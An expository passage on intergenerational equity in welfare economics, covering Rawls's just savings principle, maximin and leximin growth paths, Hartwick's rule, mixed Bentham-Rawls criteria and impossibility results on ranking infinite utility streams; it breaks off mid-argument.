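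Rawls's alternative is a "just savings principle". The people behind the veil know that they are contemporaries but not which generation they belong to. Because their choice cannot change whether earlier generations saved, they would have no reason to agree to save anything. Rawls therefore assumes that they care about their near descendants and that they must choose a principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. They then work out a saving rate for each level of wealth by asking what they would set aside for their children and what they would feel entitled to claim from their parents. Poor societies save at a low rate and richer ones at a higher rate. Net saving falls to zero once just institutions are secure, which may happen well before a society is rich. Within each generation, the worst off still have priority, but only after the required saving.

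Rawls also rejects discounting based only on distance in time. If people today can count the future for less, people in the future can count today for less, and neither discount is better justified. He accepts that discounting can stop a utilitarian from demanding huge sacrifices of early generations, but he takes the need for this correction as a sign that the utilitarian principle is wrong.

Rawls admits that his just savings principle rules out extremes but doesn't specify savings rates, so an agent can't maximise it. Economists instead used the simple version of maximin that he had rejected.

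### Maximin in the small economy

The small economy starts with capital of 100 and earns 5% a period. If every generation gets at least m, the budget has to cover

m/1.05 + m/1.05² + m/1.05³ + … = 20m,

and since the budget is 100, m can't exceed 5. Constant consumption of 5 reaches this limit and uses up the whole budget, so nobody can have more than 5 unless someone else has less. The only maximin plan is to consume 5, save 100 and repeat for ever.

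That saving keeps the capital stock constant. If the first generation gave up a hundredth of a unit and its successors left the proceeds invested, the 200th generation would have about 165 units more. A maximin agent rejects this plan because the first generation would have 4.99 units instead of 5.

Ha-Huy and Nguyen (2019), in *Saving and dissaving under Ramsey-Rawls criterion*, prove that the result also holds when extra capital adds less and less to output, provided the initial stock is below the "golden rule" level, the one that supports the highest constant consumption. Suppose a generation runs the stock down by one unit to consume a bit more. Below the golden rule, the next generation's output falls by more than one unit. To keep its consumption up, that generation has to run the stock down further, and the shortfall keeps growing. Above the golden rule, the agent has many optimal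 plans, because it can use up the excess capital in infinitely many ways without lowering the worst level.

### Exhaustible resources and Hartwick's rule

In 1974 the economist Robert Solow applied maximin to an economy that also uses up a resource such as oil. Keeping the capital stock unchanged would be disastrous in such an economy. If production always needs some oil, extraction has to dwindle, and consumption can hold steady only if more machines and buildings make up for the missing oil. Hamilton (1995) credits Solow with proving that a path with the highest possible constant consumption exists. He also notes that people who aim for sustainability rather than Rawlsian fairness end up solving the same problem.

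Hartwick (1977), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources*, gave a simple rule for staying on such a path, which is to invest all the income from the resource in reproducible capital. To see why this keeps consumption constant, write K for capital, R for the amount extracted, r for the return on capital and p for the price of the resource, and let a prime stand for the rate of change over time. Consumption C is output minus investment K′. Output changes at the rate rK′ + pR′, so

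C′ = rK′ + pR′ − K″.

Hartwick's rule sets K′ = pR, which means that K″ = p′R + pR′. Substituting both gives

C′ = R(rp − p′).

Efficient extraction requires the price of the resource to rise at the rate r, so that p′ = rp, because otherwise society would gain by extracting some of it earlier or later. Consumption then doesn't change.

Suppose output is K^0.3 × R^0.1, where K is capital and R is the amount of the resource extracted each period. The workforce is fixed, and the economy starts with 100 units of capital and 100 of the resource. The highest constant consumption is about 3.49 a period. Output is 3.88, of which a tenth goes into new capital. Extraction starts at 0.78 a period and falls to an eighth of that after about 258 periods, when capital has doubled. The resource never runs out. Consumption can stay at this level for ever because capital's exponent is larger than the resource's.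 If it were smaller, no positive level of consumption could last for ever.

Following Hartwick's rule does not guarantee that consumption is sustainable. If the same economy starts with consumption of 4.05 instead of 3.49 and invests all its resource income, consumption stays constant for about 37 periods, until the resource runs out and output drops to zero. A government therefore can't tell from its investment accounts alone whether it is on the maximin path. The converse does hold, and *On the Sustainable Program in Solow's Model* (Withagen, Asheim and Buchholz, 2002) defends it against critics. Any efficient path with constant consumption must follow Hartwick's rule.

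Maximin looks best against its main rival, maximising a discounted sum, in resource economies. *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity* (Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long, 2007) reports that in Solow's model, an agent that maximises a discounted sum lets consumption fall towards zero, however small the discount rate, even though a constant positive level is feasible.

### Does maximin perpetuate poverty?

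If the small economy starts with capital of 10 instead of 100, the maximin plan gives every generation 0.5 forever. If the first fifty generations consumed 0.4 instead, every later generation could have about 1.55, three times as much. A maximin agent rejects this alternative, even if the early sacrifice is tiny and the later gains are enormous. This is essentially Rawls's own objection, and it is most serious when a society is too poor to maintain decent institutions.

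One reply is that the next generation can repay one that saves if their lives overlap. Edmund Phelps and John Riley studied maximin with overlapping generations in 1978. *Intertemporal Justice* explains that, in this setting, people who save when young can receive part of the proceeds when old, so net saving need not be zero. Suppose a young person in the small economy saves one more unit, which yields 1.05 next period. The saver can take back 1 in old age, which leaves their undiscounted lifetime total unchanged, and the next generation inherits the other 0.05. This allows some growth, but repayment has to come while the saver is alive. A forest that matures in a century, or research that brings benefits only after two, is still a pure loss to whoever funds it.

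The economist John Roemer gives another reply. He accepts that each generation has a right to be as well off as any other, but adds that people can waive their rights. Many parents want their children to live better than they did. If a generation wants its successors to be better off, it may give up its claim to equality without being wronged.

The usual way to build this into an objective is to choose a growth rate g and maximise the first generation's welfare while requiring welfare to grow by at least g each period. In the small economy, with consumption as the measure of welfare, the first generation consumes 100 × (0.05 − g).

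| Required growth | First generation | First generation to exceed 5 | 100th generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | none | 5 |
| 1% | 4 | 24th | 10.7 |
| 2% | 3 | 27th | 21.3 |

This is the discounted minimum, minₜ βᵗ⁻¹uₜ, with β = 1/(1 + g). The formula makes an agent favour the future, which seems perverse if the designer wants to give the future less weight but is what the designer intends if the aim is to require growth. The return on capital limits how high the designer can set g. With g at 5%, the first generation would get nothing.

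Whether the waiver is convincing depends on who grants it. A generation can give up its own claim, but an agent that plans for the future has to decide for people who haven't said anything, and the poorest have the most to lose if it guesses wrong. If welfare includes people's concern for their descendants, a sacrifice they gladly make may not lower their welfare, and then no waiver is needed. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long exclude such concern by interpreting utility as a person's standard of living, so even a willing sacrifice counts as a loss.

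### Gains above the lowest level

None of these replies deals with maximin's indifference to gains above the lowest level. Suppose a drought leaves the first generation with 2 whatever the agent does. The streams (2, 5, 5) and (2, 2, 2) then score the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer the first. Once the worst period is in the past or unavoidable, a maximin agent aims only to keep other periods from being even worse.

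Leximin, which Amartya Sen proposed in 1970, breaks this tie for finite streams by comparing the next-lowest levels when the lowest are equal. Here the lowest levels are both 2, but the second-lowest are 5 and 2, so leximin prefers (2, 5, 5). Asheim and Zuber (2011) note in *A Complete and Strongly Anonymous Leximin Relation on Infinite Streams* that leximin satisfies both strong Pareto and anonymity in finite streams. It does not solve the problem of poverty, though, because it still ranks (3, 3, 3) above (2.9, 100, 100). In the small economy, a leximin agent, like a maximin agent, holds consumption at 5 for ever, because the maximin plan is unique and so there are no ties to break.

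Leximin requires sorting each stream from lowest to highest, which may be impossible if the stream is infinite. The stream 1, 0, 0, 0, … can't be sorted this way, because the 1 must have a finite position and zeros will always follow it. Several economists have therefore applied leximin to finite opening segments. The most restrictive version compares two streams only if they are identical from some date onwards, so it can't rank a constant stream of 2 above a constant stream of 1. Walter Bossert, Yves Sprumont and Kotaro Suzumura fixed that case in 2007 by also allowing comparisons where, after some date, every generation does at least as well in one stream as in the other. Later versions compare more streams, but those that keep strong Pareto and transitivity still leave some pairs unranked.

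Asheim and Zuber get a complete ranking by ignoring some generations. They first find the stream's lim inf, the lowest level that it keeps approaching. If only finitely many generations are below this level, they lower the welfare of everyone above it to that level and sort the resulting welfare levels. If infinitely many are below it, they keep only those generations and sort their welfare levels. Either way, the list has a lowest entry, a second-lowest and so on, so leximin applies as usual.

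Asheim and Zuber's ranking can reverse the one based on finite segments, as it does for the streams 0, 1, 1, 1, … and 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …. Over any finite number of initial periods, the lowest level is 0 in the first stream and above 0 in the second, so the rules based on finite segments rank the second higher. Asheim and Zuber rank the first higher, in which only one period is below 1. Their answer seems better in this case, since the second stream leaves all but the first hundred periods below 0.01.

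The drawback is that they count 1, 0, 0, 0, … as no better than 0, 0, 0, 0, …, although the first generation is better off and nobody is worse off. Asheim and Zuber suggest that it may be reasonable to disregard a generation if infinitely many others are worse off. This is a good reason not to help that generation by harming the others, but a much weaker reason to deny it a benefit that harms nobody. Maximin over an endless horizon has the same problem with gains that harm nobody, since the infimum fails weak Pareto.

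### Combining the minimum with a discounted sum

An agent can also respond to gains above the minimum if it adds a second term to its objective. Ngo Van Long proposed this in March 2007 and developed it with Francisco Alvarez-Cuadrado under the name "mixed Bentham–Rawls criterion", after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. It scores a stream by

(1 − θ) × (discounted sum of utilities) + θ × (infimum of utilities),

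where θ is a weight between 0 and 1. A generation above the minimum counts through the first term, and the worst-off generation counts through both.

Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long defend the mixture by treating each party behind Rawls's veil as a family line. A family line is like one long-lived individual, who may discount their own future, but it is also many people, and the worst off among them have a special claim. Rawls would probably reject the claim about discounting, because he thinks it irrational even for an individual to care less about something merely because it comes later.

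The agent can find the best plan by first picking a floor for welfare and then maximising the discounted sum without letting any period fall below that floor. Raising the floor improves the worst-off period but limits how large the discounted sum can be. The agent chooses the floor at which these two effects balance.

Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long calculated consumption for an economy that starts with half the capital it would eventually have under discounted utilitarianism. With pure discounting, the first generation consumes only 71% of the long-run level because it saves so heavily. With maximin, every generation consumes 89%. Under the mixed criterion, consumption stays at about 83% for five generations and then grows towards the same long-run level as under discounting. They describe the two terms as having equal weight (θ = 0.5), but at their 5% discount rate the discounted sum of a constant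 stream is twenty times its level. The minimum therefore contributes only a twenty-first of the score, yet it noticeably changes how much the first few generations consume.

If the economy starts out rich, the floor protects later generations instead. In one example, people value a renewable resource for its own sake as well as for its use, and the initial stock is four times what discounting would eventually leave. Under the mixed criterion, people run the stock down for 120 generations and then stop for good, leaving 80% more than discounting would.

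Ha-Huy and Nguyen worked out exactly when the floor binds, using the same criterion with discrete periods. For the small economy, welfare is the logarithm of consumption, and the discounted sum is normalised so that the weights on the two terms are comparable. With capital of 100 again, the best plans are as follows.

| Discount factor | Weight on the minimum | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 10.5 at first, then falls 5.5% a generation towards zero |
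| 0.9 | one-third | 7 at first, falls to 4.7 by the 8th generation, then 4.58 for ever |
| 0.9 | 0.53 or more | 5 for ever |
| 0.97 | 0 | 3.15 at first, then grows about 1.9% a generation |
| 0.97 | one-third | 4.67 for 44 generations, then grows about 1.9% a generation |

What matters is whether 1.05β is above or below 1. At β = 0.9 it is below. The agent wants to consume early, so the floor protects everyone after some date. If the weight on the minimum is large enough, the discounted sum has no effect and the agent follows the maximin plan exactly. Writing λ for the weight on the minimum, this happens when

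λ/(1 − λ) ≥ (1 − 1.05β)/0.05.

At β = 0.9 the right side is 1.1, which makes the threshold about 0.524.

At β = 0.97, 1.05β is above 1, so the agent wants to save, and the floor protects the earliest generations. Ha-Huy and Nguyen prove that no threshold exists in this case. Any positive weight on the discounted sum makes the agent accept a minimum slightly below 5, because a very small early sacrifice gains so much by compounding. The mixed criterion therefore avoids the poverty trap if the agent is patient enough, but the length of the lean period depends on a weight that nobody has derived from anything more basic. The agent may also want to revise its plan later, because the best floor depends on its starting stock.

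### Maximin over discount factors

Ha-Huy and Nguyen also interpret the mixed criterion as describing an agent that is unsure how to weight the periods. If the agent considers every set of positive weights that add up to 1, and judges each stream by the weights that make it look worst, the stream's score is its infimum, because nearly all the weight can fall on the worst period. If the agent mostly trusts one discount factor but has some doubt, and so gives weight λ to this worst case, the stream's score is the mixed criterion.

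An agent might instead be sure that the weights come from some constant discount factor δ, without knowing which. In 2018, Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique gave axioms for judging a stream by the least favourable discount factor in a set. With every δ between 0 and 1 in the set, the score is

inf over δ of (1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …).

Maximin over discount factors can rank streams differently from maximin over periods. The stream 5, 0, 5, 5, 5, … has a minimum of 0, but its normalised sum, 5 − 5δ(1 − δ), is lowest at δ = 0.5, where it is 3.75. A constant stream of 3 therefore ranks above it under maximin over periods but below it under maximin over discount factors. If the zero comes in the tenth period instead of the second, the lowest normalised sum is about 4.8, because no discount factor puts much weight on a single period in the middle of a stream. But a bad first period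 gets nearly all the weight when δ is close to 0.

In *A tale of two Rawlsian criteria*, Ha-Huy (2019) proves that maximin over periods and maximin over discount factors have the same optimal value in a standard growth economy. He assumes that output increases with capital at a diminishing rate and that utility is increasing and strictly concave, meaning that each extra unit of consumption adds less welfare than the one before. If the initial capital stock is no higher than the golden rule level, the only best plan under either criterion is to keep the stock constant. If it is higher, every plan that is best under maximin over periods is also best under maximin over discount factors, but he doesn't show the reverse.

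The small economy, where the return never falls and the golden rule level is infinite, shows why the plans coincide. Let welfare again be the logarithm of consumption. Consuming 5 for ever gives the same normalised score at every discount factor. At δ = 1/1.05, or about 0.952, impatience exactly cancels the return on capital, so consuming 5 for ever scores higher than any other plan. Every other plan therefore has a lower worst case across discount factors.

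Strict concavity is essential to this argument. If welfare is simply consumption, all plans that spend the whole budget tie at δ = 1/1.05. Consider the feasible stream 5.91, 3.10, 6, 5, 5, 5, …. To within rounding, its score at any discount factor is

5 + (1 − δ)(δ − 0.952)²,

which is never below 5. Under maximin over discount factors, this stream ties with constant consumption of 5, even though the second generation gets only 3.10. The optimal values still agree, but the plans no longer have to. The equivalence also requires that the agent can choose any path the economy allows. An agent that has to choose between 5, 0, 5, 5, 5, … and a constant 3 will choose differently under the two criteria, whatever the best plan in a growth model would be.

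The agent's plan also depends on the range of discount factors. Ha-Huy reports a result from earlier work with two co-authors, in which the set includes only discount factors between a lower and an upper limit. If the economy is poor enough that growth is optimal even under the lowest factor, the agent follows the plan that is optimal under that factor. In the small economy with logarithmic welfare, if the range is 0.96 to 0.99, consumption starts at 4.2 and grows by 0.8% a generation. A range from 0.9 to 0.99 includes 0.952, so consumption stays at 5 for ever.

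## Why equal treatment and efficiency conflict over an endless future

Over a finite horizon, an agent can satisfy both finite anonymity and strong Pareto by using either the undiscounted sum of utilities or leximin. Over an endless horizon, the discounted sum violates finite anonymity and the infimum violates strong Pareto. Economists spent about fifty years working out whether some other rule could satisfy both axioms. The answer depends on whether the rule must be continuous, whether it must assign each stream a number, and whether it must be possible to write down.

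### Continuity and impatience

In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), Tjalling Koopmans showed that a few simple postulates about valuing an endless consumption programme imply impatience, a preference for having the better outcome sooner, for broad classes of programmes. Economists now usually cite a 1972 version of his theorem. Lauwers states this version, which has five axioms, for a social welfare order on all bounded streams, meaning those whose levels stay between some lower and upper limit.

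- Continuity: small enough changes to two streams can't reverse a strict ranking between them. The size of a change is the largest change in any single period.
- Sensitivity: changing only the first period's level makes a difference in at least one case.
- Independence: the ranking of levels in period 1, in periods 1 and 2 together, or from period 2 onwards doesn't depend on the levels in the other periods.
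- Stationarity: if two streams start with the same level, deleting it and moving everything else forward by one period leaves their ranking unchanged.
- Monotonicity: a stream in which no generation is worse off is at least as good.

Any order that satisfies all five ranks streams by

(1 − β)(u(x₁) + βu(x₂) + β²u(x₃) + …),

for some β strictly between 0 and 1 and some continuous function u that never decreases. The axioms leave open how large β is and what shape u has.

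Under independence, each period contributes its own term to the sum, and under stationarity, each term's weight is a fixed multiple β of the one before. Continuity then requires β to be below 1. Suppose instead that β = 1 and u(x) = x, and compare (1, 0, 0, 0, …) with (0, ε, ε, ε, …), where ε is a small gain. Enough generations gaining ε will outweigh the first generation's loss of 1, so the second stream is better however small ε is. But as ε shrinks, the second stream approaches (0, 0, 0, …), since no period differs from zero by more than ε. By continuity, (0, 0, 0, …) is then at least as good as (1, 0, 0, …), but the sum ranks it lower. With β below 1, this contradiction doesn't arise, because the weighted future gains total only βε/(1 − β), which shrinks with ε.

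Koopmans professed an ethical preference for neutrality between generations and gave it up only because it contradicted his other postulates. In his Nobel lecture he said that discounting merely denies remote generations a permanently higher level of consumption that would require a large sacrifice from the present: "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin." Kenneth Arrow argued similarly in 1999 that equal treatment could require the first generation to sacrifice almost everything for a perpetual stream of benefits. Lauwers replies that this argument assumes consumption never falls. If growth gives way to decline, as it does when a discounting agent cuts down the forest, discounting may be a more serious wrong than Koopmans suggested.

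Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, examined what impatience follows from several sets of axioms, using two notions of when streams are close. Under the first, two streams are close if they nearly agree over a long initial run of periods, whatever happens afterwards. A ranking that is continuous in this sense cannot satisfy both finite anonymity and strong Pareto. Let eₙ be the stream with 1 in period n and 0 in every other period. Finite anonymity makes all these streams equally good. As n grows, eₙ approaches the stream of zeros, so continuity makes the stream of zeros at least as good as e₁, but strong Pareto makes it worse. This conflict is not very surprising, since that notion of closeness already disregards the distant future.

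Koopmans's axiom uses the second notion, under which two streams are close if their largest difference in any period is small. The stream eₙ then stays at a distance of 1 from the stream of zeros, however large n is, so the quick argument fails. The conflict remains, though. Diamond's theorem, which he credited to Menahem Yaari, is that no social welfare order on streams with levels between 0 and 1 satisfies continuity, strong Pareto and finite anonymity. In 2003 Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel showed that this is still true when weak Pareto replaces strong Pareto.

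Continuity allows each stream to be given a numerical score. Any stream x can be compared with constant streams c, c, c, …. At c = 0 the constant stream is no better than x, and at c = 1 it is no worse. As c rises, continuity rules out a jump from "worse than x" to "better than x", so some constant stream is as good as x. Strong Pareto ensures that there is only one. Its level c is the score for x, and better streams have higher scores, so the scores form a social welfare function. If no social welfare function can satisfy strong Pareto and finite anonymity, Diamond's theorem follows.

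Lauwers calls continuity "manipulable" because each way of measuring distance between streams gives a different axiom, and under one of them every order is continuous. Lars-Gunnar Svensson thought that with infinitely many generations a continuity assumption is more than a technicality, because it also "reflects a value judgment". Either way, deriving the conflict without continuity would be more convincing.

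### No social welfare function, even for zeros and ones

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no social welfare function on the set of all infinite streams satisfies both finite anonymity and strong Pareto, even if each generation's welfare can only be 0 or 1. Any larger set of welfare levels contains two that can take the place of 0 and 1, so the result holds whenever welfare can vary at all.

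The proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that such a function, W, exists. All the fractions strictly between 0 and 1 can be listed in a sequence, such as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5 and so on, and the nth fraction is assigned to generation n. For every real number r between 0 and 1, the stream x(r) gives a generation 1 if its fraction is less than r, and 0 otherwise. A second stream, z(r), is x(r) with its first 0 raised to 1. Here are some of the entries for r = 0.45 and r = 0.48.

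| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | … | 36 | … | 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 2/5 | … | 5/11 | … | 6/13 |
| x(0.45) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … | 0 | … | 0 |
| z(0.45) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … | 0 | … | 0 |
| x(0.48) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … | 1 | … | 1 |

One generation is better off in z(r) than in x(r), and none is worse off. By strong Pareto, W(z(r)) is greater than W(x(r)), so there is a gap between the two numbers.

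We now show that x(s) is better than z(r) for any s greater than r. Every generation with 1 in x(r) also has 1 in x(s), and infinitely many others have 1 in x(s) but not in x(r), because there are infinitely many fractions between r and s. z(r) has just one more 1 than x(r). If the generation with that extra 1 also has 1 in x(s), then x(s) is at least as good as z(r) for every generation and better for infinitely many, so x(s) is better by strong Pareto.

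In the table, the extra 1 in z(0.45) goes to generation 1, which has 0 in x(0.48). Strong Pareto can't rank the two streams directly, since generation 1 is better off in z(0.45) and generation 36 is better off in x(0.48). But by finite anonymity, swapping the levels of generations 1 and 36 in z(0.45) gives an equally good stream. Nobody is better off in the swapped stream than in x(0.48), and generation 51 is worse off. By strong Pareto, x(0.48) is therefore better than the swapped stream, and so better than z(0.45). The same swap works for any r and s, since there is always another fraction between them.

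So if r is less than s, then

W(x(r)) < W(z(r)) < W(x(s)) < W(z(s)).

The gap for r lies entirely below the gap for s. Every real number between 0 and 1 therefore has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap. As in the proof that no function represents leximin, there are too few fractions for every gap to contain one, so W does not exist.

The leximin proof needed a continuum of welfare levels but only two people. Here two levels are enough, because there are as many endless streams of zeros and ones as there are real numbers.

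Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2009) show in *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams* that the impossibility remains even if strong Pareto is weakened to let the function ignore gains to finitely many generations. Dubey and colleagues go further by replacing each generation in the proof with a block of generations. The nth block ends at generation n! and contains a share 1 − 1/n of all generations up to that point. The fourth block runs from generation 7 to generation 24, so it contains 18 of the first 24. Raising infinitely many whole blocks from 0 to 1 therefore benefits nearly everyone, if we count up to the end of a late enough raised block. Even if the function has to rise only for improvements this widespread, it can't also satisfy finite anonymity.

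Weak Pareto requires almost nothing when the only welfare levels are 0 and 1, because everyone gains only if the stream of zeros becomes the stream of ones. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2021) reports a 2007 proof by Basu and Mitra that no social welfare function satisfies both finite anonymity and weak Pareto if welfare can take any value between 0 and 1. An agent with a fine enough scale of welfare therefore can't have a score that treats generations equally and rises whenever all of them gain. The result depends on the scale, since such a function does exist if welfare comes in whole numbers from 1 upwards.

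### An order that exists but that nobody can describe

An agent could compare streams in pairs without scoring them. Svensson (1980), in *Equity Among Generations*, showed that this is possible in principle by proving that a social welfare order on all streams with levels between 0 and 1 can satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, sketches the proof. It starts with the comparisons that the two axioms settle by themselves. The agent ranks x above y if it can rearrange finitely many of x's levels so that no generation is worse off than in y and at least one is better off. This leaves many pairs unranked, such as 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …, so the agent has to extend the partial ranking to a complete one. With finitely many streams, it could pick an unranked pair, decide it either way, add whatever follows by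 transitivity, and go on to the next pair. But there are uncountably many streams, so the pairs cannot be listed. Svensson relied instead on a 1930 theorem by Edward Szpilrajn that every partial ranking has a complete extension. The proof of that theorem uses the axiom of choice, which states that any collection of non-empty sets has a function that picks one member from each, even if nobody can give a rule for picking.

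A second construction, in Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, gives a better idea of the choices involved. For each horizon T, the agent compares total welfare over the first T periods. Consider these two streams:

x = 0.5, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …
y = 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

After any odd number of periods, x is ahead by 0.5, and after any even number, y is ahead by 0.5. To rank them, the agent has to decide whether the odd or the even horizons are decisive. It must also choose a decisive set for every other division of the horizons into two sets, and these choices have to be consistent. If two sets are decisive, the horizons they share must also form a decisive set, and no finite set may be decisive. Mathematicians call such a system a free ultrafilter. Each one gives the agent a complete order that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity.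 The axiom of choice guarantees that free ultrafilters exist, but nobody can specify one.

Fleurbaey and Michel conjectured in 2003 that no order satisfying finite anonymity and weak Pareto has an explicit description. William Zame and Luc Lauwers independently confirmed the conjecture by different methods.

Zame's central theorem is that no social welfare order is measurable if it satisfies finite anonymity and either weak Pareto on streams with levels between 0 and 1 or strong Pareto on streams of zeros and ones. A ranking is measurable if, when two streams are drawn at random, there is a definite probability that the first is at least as good as the second.

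For zeros and ones, the proof starts with two random streams, each produced by separate tosses of a fair coin, one for each generation. The order is assumed to be measurable. By finite anonymity, rearranging finitely many tosses doesn't change which stream is better. By a theorem of Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage, an event of this kind has a probability of either 0 or 1. Each stream is as likely as the other to be better, and they can't both be better with probability 1, so both probabilities are 0. The two streams are therefore equally good with probability 1, so some fixed stream z is exactly as good as a random stream with probability 1.

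Reversing the first generation's toss in the random stream leaves the stream just as random, so the altered stream is also exactly as good as z with probability 1. The two streams are therefore equally good, even though they differ only in the first generation, which has 1 in one stream and 0 in the other. This contradicts strong Pareto, so the order can't be measurable.

In 1970 Robert Solovay constructed a model of set theory in which every set of real numbers is measurable and all the usual axioms hold except the full axiom of choice. The model keeps a weaker principle, dependent choice, which allows an endless sequence of choices in which each depends on the ones before. According to Zame, formal economics and classical analysis almost never need a stronger form of choice. Solovay's model contains no order like Svensson's, so nobody can prove that such an order exists from the usual axioms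 with dependent choice in place of the full axiom of choice.

One theorem in Zame's paper is false. It implies that under any order like Svensson's, the two streams in almost every pair are equally good. In a correction with the same title, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen slightly modify Svensson's construction and get an order that strictly ranks almost all pairs. Zame's mistake was to use a step that is valid for measurable sets but not for all sets. His main theorem still holds, because its proof assumes measurability and derives a contradiction.

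Lauwers assumes even less than strong Pareto. Under his axiom, intermediate Pareto, a stream is better if infinitely many generations gain and none loses. He proves that any ranking of streams of zeros and ones that satisfies this axiom and finite anonymity either leaves some streams unranked or has no explicit description.

To prove it, Lauwers turns each infinite set of dates into a pair of streams. For the dates 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21 and so on, stream A gives 1 to generations 1–2, 6–9, 15–20 and so on, and 0 to the others. Stream B gives 1 to generations 3–5, 10–14, 21–27 and so on, and 0 to the others. Suppose the order ranks B above A. If we delete the first date and build the pair again, the new A is the old B, and the new B is the old A without the 1s for generations 1–2. The new A is therefore better than the new B, which reverses the ranking. Lauwers shows that deleting suitable dates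 also changes the ranking if A was better or if the two were equally good. So every infinite set of dates has infinite subsets that produce different rankings.

Mathematicians call a collection with this property a non-Ramsey set, after Frank Ramsey, who called discounting indefensible. A complete and efficient order that treats generations equally, as Ramsey wanted, requires such a set, though Ramsey's theorem rules out the equivalent for finite combinations. In 1977 Adrian Mathias proved that Solovay's model contains no non-Ramsey sets.

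Solovay's construction assumes that an extremely large kind of infinity exists. Greinecker and Nielsen note that a later result makes it possible to avoid this assumption. *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2019) connects these rankings with a third type of irregular set, which mathematicians can exclude without assuming any large infinity.

### What a designer can write down

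Leximin for two people is easy to apply even though it has no numerical score, whereas an order like Svensson's comes without a procedure for applying it.

Zame makes this precise by calling a ranking definable if some formula of set theory picks out exactly the pairs of streams in which the first is at least as good as the second. The formula may refer to a specific real number, even one with infinitely many digits. He shows that no one can prove from the standard axioms of set theory, including choice, that any given definable ranking is complete and transitive and also satisfies finite anonymity and weak Pareto.

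The rules that economists and engineers write are built from sums, limits, minimums and comparisons. Such rankings are measurable, so by Zame's main theorem they can't have all these properties. A complete rule of this kind for all streams with levels between 0 and 1 either treats some generations unequally or fails to rank a stream higher after some change that benefits everyone.

Lauwers concludes that non-constructive orders have no place in a debate about policy, and that at most two of completeness, anonymity and Pareto are compatible. He thinks Svensson's theorem contributes almost nothing to the question of how to rank streams. He seems right about guidance, since an agent can't consult an order that nobody can specify. But the theorem does show that the axioms don't contradict one another. Someone can coherently hold both equal treatment and efficiency as moral principles and also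 believe that any two futures are comparable, even though they can't turn that belief into a procedure.

### What discounting and the infimum give up

The discounted sum satisfies strong Pareto and continuity but violates finite anonymity. The infimum satisfies finite anonymity but not even weak Pareto. Halving every level of the stream 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … leaves its infimum at 0, and so does cutting every level by 99%, so a maximin agent would be indifferent to either change.

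The infimum in fact treats generations equally in a much stronger sense than finite anonymity requires. It stays the same under every rearrangement of a stream, including those that move infinitely many generations. Lauwers calls this strong anonymity, and he reports an example by Fleurbaey and Michel in which it conflicts directly with weak Pareto. Write the generations in the order …, 5, 3, 1, 2, 4, 6, … and give them these levels:

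| Generation | … | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | … | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.83 | … |
| After | … | 1/3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.83 | 1.88 | … |

The second row contains the same levels as the first, each moved one place to the left, but every generation is better off. An agent that regards all rearrangements as equally good has to ignore this gain. It also has to treat a stream in which 99 of every 100 generations are at level 1 and the other is at level 0 as no better than one with the proportions reversed, because both streams contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so one is a rearrangement of the other.

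Lauwers (1997) axiomatises both rules in *Rawlsian equity and generalised utilitarianism with an infinite population* and links this trade-off to the welfare comparisons each rule needs. He bases the discounted sum on strong Pareto and the infimum on anonymity. As with a finite population, the sum requires comparing units of welfare, while the infimum requires comparing levels.

Applying the same increasing function to everyone's welfare never changes a maximin ranking, but it can change a discounted one. With β = 0.9 and u(x) = x, the discounted sum ranks (2, 2, 0, 0, …) above (0, 4, 0, 0, …), by 3.8 to 3.6, but if we square every level, it ranks the second stream higher, by 14.4 to 7.6. Shifting one generation's zero point can change a maximin ranking but not a discounted one. Adding 10 to the first generation's level in two streams raises both discounted scores by 10, so their order stays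 the same. Maximin, which compares infimums, ranks (3, 2, 5, 5, …) above (1, 5, 5, 5, …), by 2 to 1. After the shift, the streams are (13, 2, 5, 5, …) and (11, 5, 5, 5, …), and maximin ranks the second higher, by 5 to 2.

### Explicit concern for the worse off

Economists have mainly studied three axioms that favour the worse off. Each compares two streams that differ for only two generations. In moving from one stream to the other, the worse-off generation gains and the better-off one loses, but the worse-off generation does not overtake the other.

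The Pigou–Dalton principle covers only transfers in which one generation gains exactly what the other loses, and it ranks the result strictly better. Hammond equity, which Peter Hammond introduced in 1976, puts no limit on the loss, as long as the generation that loses stays better off than the one that gains. In a move from (1, 100, 5, 5, …) to (2, 3, 5, 5, …), one generation loses 97 and another gains 1, and under Hammond equity the second stream is at least as good. Strong equity applies to the same cases but ranks the second stream strictly better.

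Hammond equity is easy to satisfy by itself. Ranking streams by their infimum satisfies it, along with continuity, monotonicity and strong anonymity. Difficulties arise when we require either a strict preference for more equal streams or strong Pareto.

In 2008 Chiaki Hara, Tomoichi Shinotsuka, Kotaro Suzumura and Yongsheng Xu proved that the Pigou–Dalton principle conflicts with continuity even in the absence of any Pareto or anonymity axiom. Their theorem uses a weak form of continuity and doesn't require a complete or even transitive ranking, only one without cycles of strict preference. For a social welfare order with full continuity, two streams are enough to show the problem:

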